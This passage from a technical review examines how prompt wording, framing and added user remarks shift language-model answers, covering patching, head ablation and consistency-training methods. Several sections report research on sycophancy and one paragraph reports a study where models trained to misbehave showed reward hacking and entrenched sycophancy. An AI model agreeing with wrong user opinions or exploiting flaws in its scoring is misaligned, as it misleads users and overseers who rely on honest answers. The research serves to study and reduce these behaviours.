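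The versions differ in facts as well as slant, so a change of verdict could be reasonable. In one dilemma, the sympathetic version is the account of a man who says that every nation has agreed to exterminate his people, and the condemning version is the account of a refugee boy whose family is killed in the man's attack. A stricter set of ten dilemmas, with the same length, style and emotional vocabulary in each version, still gave a shift of 10.78 logits in the tuned model.

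To find where the framing takes effect, the researchers patched last-token states at layer 20 of the tuned model's 34. They excluded dilemmas where the two versions differed by less than 2 logits, then repeated the analysis with a cutoff of 4.

| State copied | Recovery, gap of at least 2 (83 dilemmas) | Recovery, gap of at least 4 (65 dilemmas) |
|---|---|---|
| Condemning into sympathetic | 0.885 | 0.787 |
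| Sympathetic into condemning | 0.521 | 0.234 |

The stricter figures are probably the better guide. If the figures are plain averages, the 18 dilemmas with gaps between 2 and 4 logits must have had an average recovery of about 1.2 in one direction and 1.6 in the other. Both are more than the full gap, which is again a result of dividing by a small gap.

Even under the stricter limit, copying the condemning state had a much larger effect than copying the sympathetic one. The paper attributes this to the model's tendency to condemn, since the average score was −12 for condemning versions, −8 for neutral ones and about 0 for sympathetic ones. A patch towards condemnation shifts the score in the same direction as that tendency. Another possible explanation is that later layers still read the original story and are influenced more by the boy's account than by the attacker's.

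The researchers then looked for attention heads that push the last-token state towards "Yes" more for sympathetic versions than for condemning ones. The strongest were in layers 23 and 24. Replacing the output of the top ten with its average over the dataset reduced the shift from 12.18 to 5.04 logits, a drop of 59%. Doing the same to ten random heads from the same layers made almost no difference on average (+0.23). Another ten heads worked against the shift, and removing their contribution raised it to 14.65. The researchers chose and tested the heads on the same 100 dilemmas, so the effect may be somewhat smaller on new ones.

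An experiment on directions in the state helps explain why a patch at layer 20 recovers so much even though the most important heads come later. At layer 20, removing four directions that capture how the two versions differ reduced the shift by 82%, even after the researchers had made those directions perpendicular to the difference between "Yes" and "No". Removing the yes–no direction itself reduced the shift by only 20% at layer 20, but by 81% at layer 28. The last-token state apparently contains the framing by layer 20 in a form that does not yet favour either answer, and later layers, including those heads, turn it into a preference for one.

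Nine other instruction-tuned models with 2 to 32 billion parameters also judged the sympathetic versions more favourably, by 3.60 logits in Llama-3.1-8B and up to 17.75 in Qwen2.5-32B. The paper reports the patching and the head removal only for Gemma-3-4B.

### Comparing the layers

The interventions on last-token states point mostly to the middle of the network and the layers just after it.

| Study | Model | Layers | Effect |
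|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Chu | Qwen1.5-4B | Half depth | Patch removes 57% of the gap |
| Gao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 11–20 of 28 | Swap raises accuracy and overlap slightly |
| Gao and colleagues | GLM-4-9B | 21–40 of 40 | Same, with larger gains in overlap |
| Sadanandan and Behzadan | MedGemma-4B | 17 of 34 | Removing one feature's change recovers 45% of the gap |
| *Decoded but Unused* | Gemma-3-4B, tuned | 20 of 34 | Patch recovers 23–89% of the gap |
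| *Decoded but Unused* | Gemma-3-4B, tuned | Mainly 23–24 of 34 | Ten heads account for 59% of the shift |

Part of this agreement comes from which layers the researchers chose. Gao and colleagues picked the layers where the two versions were easiest to tell apart, and Sadanandan and Behzadan patched only layer 17. They report that feature 3818 was strongest at layer 17 and predicted flips best there, with an AUC of 0.76 compared with 0.58 at layer 10 and 0.59 at layer 25. But an autoencoder is normally trained on a single layer, so feature 3818 in another layer's dictionary would be an unrelated direction. If they instead applied layer 17's dictionary to the other layers, it would naturally work best on the layer it was trained on.

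Swapping internal states at half depth changed answers in MedGemma and Qwen1.5-4B, which contradicts the strong view that middle layers absorb differences in wording, at least for the pairs tested. Sadanandan and Behzadan chose their pairs because the answers flipped, and most of Liu and Chu's templates differ in layout as well as wording. Middle layers could still absorb the difference in the many pairs whose answers stay the same.

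A late read-out failure also cannot fully explain these results. If the two runs had equivalent last-token states until the final layers, changing one feature at layer 17 could not have closed nearly half of the gap in MedGemma. Yet in Venkatesh's apple-counting study, the wrong number settled close to the output, and in the multiple-choice experiments, patches that changed the answer letter worked at later layers than patches that changed the chosen option. These findings are compatible if a difference in wording reaches the last position around the middle of the network but becomes a different output token only near the end. The framing roughly followed this course in the tuned Gemma, where it lay along directions unrelated to yes or no at layer 20 and along the yes–no direction by layer 28.

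## Training models to have the same internal states across prompt variants

Researchers can train a model to produce matching internal states for variants of a prompt, rather than patching states into a run. If the trained model changes its answer between variants less often, the earlier differences between its states probably affected its answers. But if training only the outputs to match works just as well, the location where the runs diverge matters less, because other layers can learn to compensate.

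### Two losses and how they can collapse

Let x be a reference prompt and x′ a variant of it. In output matching, the original model writes a response y to x, and training then makes the model more likely to give the same response to x′. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) gives the loss for one such method, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which for a single variant is

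L_output = −log p(y | x′)

where p is the probability under the model in training. State matching instead compares the hidden states for the two prompts:

L_state = the average of |h(x′) − h₀(x)|² over layers and token positions

Here h is the state in the model being trained and h₀ is the state in the original model. Training moves h(x′) towards h₀(x), which stays fixed.

Without a fixed reference, the loss would be |h(x′) − h(x)|², and training could move both states. A network that gives every prompt the same vector would then have zero loss but be useless. Shrinking the states would also lower the loss without making the model treat the two wordings more alike. For example, if the state for x is (4, 0) and the state for x′ is (2, 0), the loss is 4, and halving every state in the model lowers it to 1. If the reference stays at (4, 0), halving the state for x′ to (1, 0) instead raises the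 loss from 4 to 9. A fixed reference also prevents the network from giving every prompt the same vector, because one vector can't match the different references for different questions.

Replacing distance with cosine similarity would remove the reward for shrinking the states, but every state could still point in the same direction. In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, training MedGemma-4B only to give two paraphrases the same yes-or-no probabilities also collapsed the outputs, and the model answered "Yes" to every question within the first pass through the data.

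### Matching states and matching outputs

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner et al., 2025) compares a state-matching method, activation consistency training (ACT), with an output-matching method, BCT. One aim was to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's opinion even when it is wrong. The reference prompt was a multiple-choice question, and the variant added a remark such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?" The remark adds information, so the variant isn't a paraphrase, but it shouldn't change the right answer.

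An experiment before training used patching to simulate a perfect match between the internal states of two prompt variants. On questions where the user suggested a wrong answer, Gemma 2 2B avoided that answer 49% of the time. Overwriting the prompt's states with those from the plain question raised this to 86% when done at every layer and to 65% when done only at layer 20.

The 86% is about as high as it could be. Gemma 2 2B gets 61% of the plain questions right. If its errors are spread evenly over the three wrong options, it would pick the suggested one 13% of the time without the remark and avoid it 87% of the time. Patching every layer therefore seems to have removed almost all of the remark's influence, as expected, since the patched run is nearly the same as the run on the plain question.

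Training achieved much less. ACT matched the states at all layers, but only for the tokens that both versions share at the end of the prompt, because training on all positions was unstable. The table shows how often each model avoided the suggested wrong answer. The last column gives the estimated rate for a model that ignores the remark, calculated as above from its accuracy on plain questions.

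| Model | Before training | ACT (states) | BCT (outputs) | If the remark had no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 64.0% | 61.7% | 87% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 82.4% | 80.0% | 92% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 73.3% | 74.0% | 89% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 80.1% | 79.5% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 86.7% | 89.2% | 97% |

In the four Gemma models, both methods removed between a third and just over half of the remark's estimated effect. ACT did slightly better in both Gemma 2 models, while BCT did better in Gemini, where ACT's improvement was within the margin of error. Accuracy on plain questions changed little, though ACT lowered it by about 2.5 points in Gemma 2 2B and Gemini. These results give no strong reason to prefer matching internal states, as ACT does, over BCT.

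The two methods seem to change the model differently. In Gemma 3 4B, Irpan and colleagues found that BCT increased the distance between the states for the two versions, while ACT barely reduced the output loss. The increase may mean that a model can become less sycophantic while its internal states move further apart, but that depends on how they measured the distance. If they used ACT's loss, they compared the trained model's states with the original model's. Any training that changes the model could then increase the distance, even if the trained model's states for the two versions moved closer together. The output loss is also an imperfect measure of agreement, since it depends on every word of the response, and two responses can choose the same option in different words.

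When only the second half of Gemma 2 2B's layers were trained with ACT, the model avoided the suggested answer 60% of the time, compared with 64% when all layers were trained. Training the second half alone can therefore produce most of the improvement, but changes in the first half also contribute.

### Matching attention and MLP states

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) added two more internal targets. One matches the intermediate states inside each MLP, using cosine distance. The other matches each head's attention weights, which trains the model to distribute its attention over the shared text as it would without the added remark. Both methods train small additions to the attention parameters and leave the MLPs unchanged.

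The results are averages over five models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. On a test with biasing remarks not used in training, matching attention gave a bias score of 0.019 and matching MLP states gave 0.19, where lower is better. Both did substantially better than BCT. On a separate test based on MMLU, matching the residual stream worked best, with a score of 0.03. These results favour internal targets more than the earlier study, which found a near tie, so the comparison may depend on how researchers measure bias.

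The success of attention matching is consistent with the idea that an irrelevant remark changes a model's answers by changing which tokens its attention heads draw information from. It doesn't prove this, because attention weights are computed from the model's internal states, so a model can only match the weights by changing those states or how its heads respond to them.

Gautam and colleagues also report that the three internal methods work through the same linear pathway in the residual stream, while BCT learns a different direction there. The shared pathway is somewhat expected, because MLPs and attention heads both take their input from the residual stream. BCT's separate direction is more informative, since it suggests at least two ways to make a model less sensitive to the same remark.

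### Training against large internal shifts

Another approach is to let the internal states differ and train the model to respond well anyway. Fu and Barez (2025) do this with Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing (LAP) in *Same Question, Different Words*. LAP adds a vector δ to the hidden states at one layer to imitate the effect of a rewording, so it needs no written paraphrases.

LAP alternates between two loops. Let J(δ) be the model's loss on a good response to the original prompt when δ is present. The inner loop keeps the model's weights fixed and looks for

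the largest |δ| for which |J(δ) − J(0)| ≤ ε

To do this, it minimises

−|δ| + λ(|J(δ) − J(0)| − ε)

and increases λ whenever the shift changes the loss by more than ε. The outer loop then keeps δ fixed and adjusts the weights to reduce J(δ). The limit on the loss is meant to preserve the prompt's meaning, on the assumption that a faithful paraphrase doesn't make a good response much less likely.

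This limit also restricts what the model can learn from the outer loop. With ε = 0.05, the shift can lower the probability of a typical token in the response by only about 5%. The inner loop therefore finds a large but almost harmless shift, whereas the paraphrases that cause flips are seriously harmful. Ordinary latent adversarial training instead searches for the most harmful shift within a fixed distance.

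Fu and Barez chose distance as the target because of an experiment with Llama-2-13b-chat. For each of 100 requests with ten paraphrases, they found the paraphrase that got the worst response and measured how far its last-token state at layer 20 of 40 was from the original's. This distance correlated with the drop in response quality at 0.36. It was also larger than the average distance between two paraphrases of a request. But GPT-4 wrote all the paraphrases, which may share a style that the original lacks, so even harmless paraphrases could be further from the original than from one another.

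The test of LAP used the same 100 requests, and GPT-4o-mini compared each model's responses with GPT-4's. The worst-case win rate is the average of the lowest scores for each request. The output-matching baseline trains the model to answer a paraphrase with the response it gave to the original.

| Model | Measure | Ordinary fine-tuning | Output matching | LAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Worst case | 1.44% | 3.09% | 1.99% |
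| Llama-3-8B | Average | 15.39% | 11.64% | 15.48% |
| Mistral-7B | Worst case | 0.01% | 1.00% | 1.59% |
| Mistral-7B | Average | 12.62% | 10.50% | 14.05% |
| Llama-2-13B (40 requests) | Worst case | 0.04% | 1.36% | 4.01% |
| Llama-2-13B (40 requests) | Average | 13.24% | 12.99% | 14.08% |

LAP improved the worst-case win rate by 0.5 to 4 points without lowering the average. These gains are too small to be reliable, since 4 points on 40 requests amounts to winning one or two more comparisons. Fu and Barez also report two different worst-case win rates for LAP on Llama-3-8B, 1.99% in one table and 4.98% in another. They don't explain the difference, which is several times larger than LAP's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning on that model.

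Output matching gave Llama-3-8B its best worst-case result but lowered its average by nearly 4 points. The best-case win rate also fell, from 47% to 38%, so some of the consistency came from making the good responses worse.

### Which layers to train in a medical model

The MedGemma study started from the layer-17 feature from the patching experiments and trained layers 15 to 19 of the model's 34. It used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weight matrices unchanged and adds a small trainable matrix to each. The added matrices came to about 0.1% of the model's parameters.

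To prevent the collapse to "Yes", the study added the correct answer to the loss. If p and p′ are the model's yes-or-no probabilities for the original question and the paraphrase, and a is the correct answer, then

L = ½[KL(p‖p′) + KL(p′‖p)] − log p(a) − log p′(a)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same. The first part of the loss rewards agreement, and the rest rewards accuracy. The loss matches outputs, so it does not require the hidden states to become more alike.

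After training on 500 pairs, the flip rate on 158 test questions about chest X-rays fell from 14.6% to 4.4%, or from 23 questions to 7. Accuracy fell from 84.2% to 82.3%, a difference of three questions. The average change in the gap between the yes and no scores fell from 1.63 to 0.33. PadChest, the Spanish dataset, was not used in training. On 250 of its questions, the flip rate fell from 13.6% to 7.8% and accuracy rose from 66.4% to 69.4%.

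The paper then compared three ranges of layers on 355 validation examples. All three eliminated flips on these, so they differed only in the change in the yes–no gap.

| Layers trained | Average change in the yes–no gap | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.87 | – |
| 0 to 10 | 0.26 | 86% |
| 15 to 19 | 0.38 | 80% |
| 25 to 33 | 0.70 | 63% |

The early layers did better than the layers chosen because of the feature. This doesn't show that flips begin in the early layers, since a change there affects everything that follows. (The comparison may also be uneven. At the adapter size used for the other two ranges, 11 early layers would need about 9.6 million parameters, but the paper reports 4.8 million.)

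The late-layer result is more relevant to the main dispute. Training only layers 25 to 33 eliminated the flips on the validation set, even though the states up to layer 24 were unchanged and the layer-17 feature still responded to wording as strongly as before. In this model, paraphrases don't need matching middle-layer states to get the same answer, because the late layers can be trained to give the same answer despite the difference. This is consistent with the patching results, in which the feature contributed to flips, since a difference can affect the answer in one version of a model but not in another.

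### Removing framing directions without training

Some methods change a model's internal states only while it runs. *Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces one such method, Valign, to handle changes in framing. Each test scenario offers a choice between two actions. The reframed versions emphasise certain values, stress short-term or long-term consequences, or describe one option more vividly.

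Valign has three parts. A text instruction, the value anchor, tells the model to let its core values guide its judgement. The second part adds a vector w to the last-token state h at one layer, 60 to 70% of the way through the network. This vector comes from the model's own state when the researchers ask which values it uses to make decisions. The third part removes four directions, v₁ to v₄, along which changes in time horizon and vividness most affect the states:

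h′ = (h + αw) − Σᵢ [(h + αw) · vᵢ] vᵢ

where α sets the strength of w. After this step, every state has a component of zero along all four directions. It is a partial form of state matching, limited to a few directions and one layer.

The average flip rate fell from 28.6% to 13.2% in Llama-3.1-8B, from 21.9% to 18.2% in Mistral-7B and from 32.3% to 21.1% in Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows the Llama model's results when the researchers left out one part at a time. The second column gives the flip rate for paraphrases that don't change the slant.

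| Reframing | No method | Paraphrase, no method | Full Valign | No removal of directions | No added vector | No value anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values | 39.9% | 18.0% | 12.8% | 11.9% | 28.7% | 23.7% |
| Time horizon | 30.2% | 23.3% | 13.3% | 45.6% | 12.5% | 39.0% |
| Vividness | 17.4% | 18.5% | 13.4% | 32.5% | 13.2% | 31.1% |

Removing the four directions helps with reframings of time horizon and vividness, as intended. But part of this benefit only offsets harm from the rest of the method. With just the anchor and the added vector, the model flips more often on these two reframings than with no method. The added vector helps only when the reframing concerns values.

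Full Valign also brings flips below the rate for ordinary paraphrases, so it may make this model's decisions steadier in general as well as removing the effect of framing. The comparison with simpler methods is hard to interpret. When Hwang and colleagues instead instructed the models to evaluate the options objectively, flip rates rose to between 50.7% and 53.1%. Choosing at random between the two options would give 50%, so something more basic than framing may have gone wrong in those runs.

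### Losing distinctions that matter

Consistency training assumes that the difference between two prompts is irrelevant. If the two prompts in a training pair differ in meaning, the loss trains the model to ignore information it needs.

The layer-17 feature in MedGemma illustrates the risk. Earlier experiments linked it to formal wording. In the LoRA study, its average strength was 344.5 for questions about whether a finding is present and exactly zero for questions about ruling it out. "Is there evidence of pneumothorax?" and "Can you rule out pneumothorax?" call for opposite answers, so a model that couldn't tell them apart would be dangerous. Yet the feature was also zero for "Is there pleural effusion?" and 268 for "Is pleural fluid present?", which ask the same thing. The feature seems to respond to an important difference in some pairs and an irrelevant one in others, so deleting it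 could remove both differences.

Choosing the pairs by similarity score doesn't solve this, because embedding models can confuse a paraphrase with a look-alike, as the triplet test by Rizwan and colleagues showed. The MedGemma study relied on such a score, analysing only flips where the similarity between the two questions was above 0.95. A better safeguard would be to include look-alikes with different answers in both training and testing. The accuracy term in the LoRA loss partly does this, since it penalises a model for giving the same answer to questions with different correct answers.

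It is less clear what the model should ignore when prompts differ in framing or added remarks. A consequence this week can reasonably matter more than one years from now, so removing time-horizon directions may remove a relevant fact. A user's suggestion may also be right. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their models might learn to ignore too much and that their tests could have missed a loss of attention to detail.

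The reference answer can also be bad. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven consistency methods, including ACT and BCT, to models of 7 to 70 billion parameters they had first trained to misbehave in a particular way. For models trained to agree with users about arithmetic, the methods reduced this sycophancy in only 12 to 42% of runs, depending on the method, and more often made it worse. The same methods generally reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training tends to strengthen behaviors that are already stable and weaken those that depend on the exact prompt.

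### Becoming consistent by ignoring the input

A model can give every wording the same answer by ignoring whatever makes its answers vary. A model that answers questions about images may therefore ignore the image and rely on the question alone. In *Consistent but Dangerous*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested for this by removing the image and checking whether the answer changed. They compared the original MedGemma-4B with two versions trained for agreement between paraphrases, using 98 questions with five paraphrases each. A question counts as a flip here if any of its paraphrases gets a different answer.

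| MedGemma-4B | Flips | Consistent, same answer without the image | All questions with the same answer without the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42.9% | 25.5% | 55.1% |
| Layers 15 to 19 trained | 20.4% | 58.2% | 65.3% |
| All layers trained | 4.1% | 78.6% | 80.6% |

The middle column exaggerates the effect. It counts only consistent answers, so it would rise as flips fell even if the model used the image as much as before. For the same reason, the correlation of −0.89 the paper reports between flips and this measure partly results from how the measure is defined. The last column, calculated from the paper's counts, avoids this problem and still rises substantially.

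A model can use the image and still give the same answer without it. About half of these questions have the answer yes, so a model that read every image perfectly but always said no when the image was removed would give the same answer about half the time. The original model's 55.1% is close to that, but the 80.6% after training all the layers is well above it, which suggests that this training made MedGemma rely more on the question's text.

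Models can have this problem without any consistency training. In their earlier PSF-Med study, Sadanandan and Behzadan found that MedGemma-27B flipped less often than the 4B version (9.4% compared with 18.2%), but its answers matched its text-only answers more often (85.0% compared with 66.4%). LLaVA-Rad, another radiology model, flipped on only 1.5% of PadChest questions, and all of its consistent answers stayed the same without the image.

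Greater consistency doesn't have to make a model rely less on the image, however. When Sadanandan and Behzadan trained LLaVA-Rad for consistency, its flip rate on the Boston X-rays fell from 31% to 22%, and the share of answers that stayed the same without the image also fell, from 79% to 68%.
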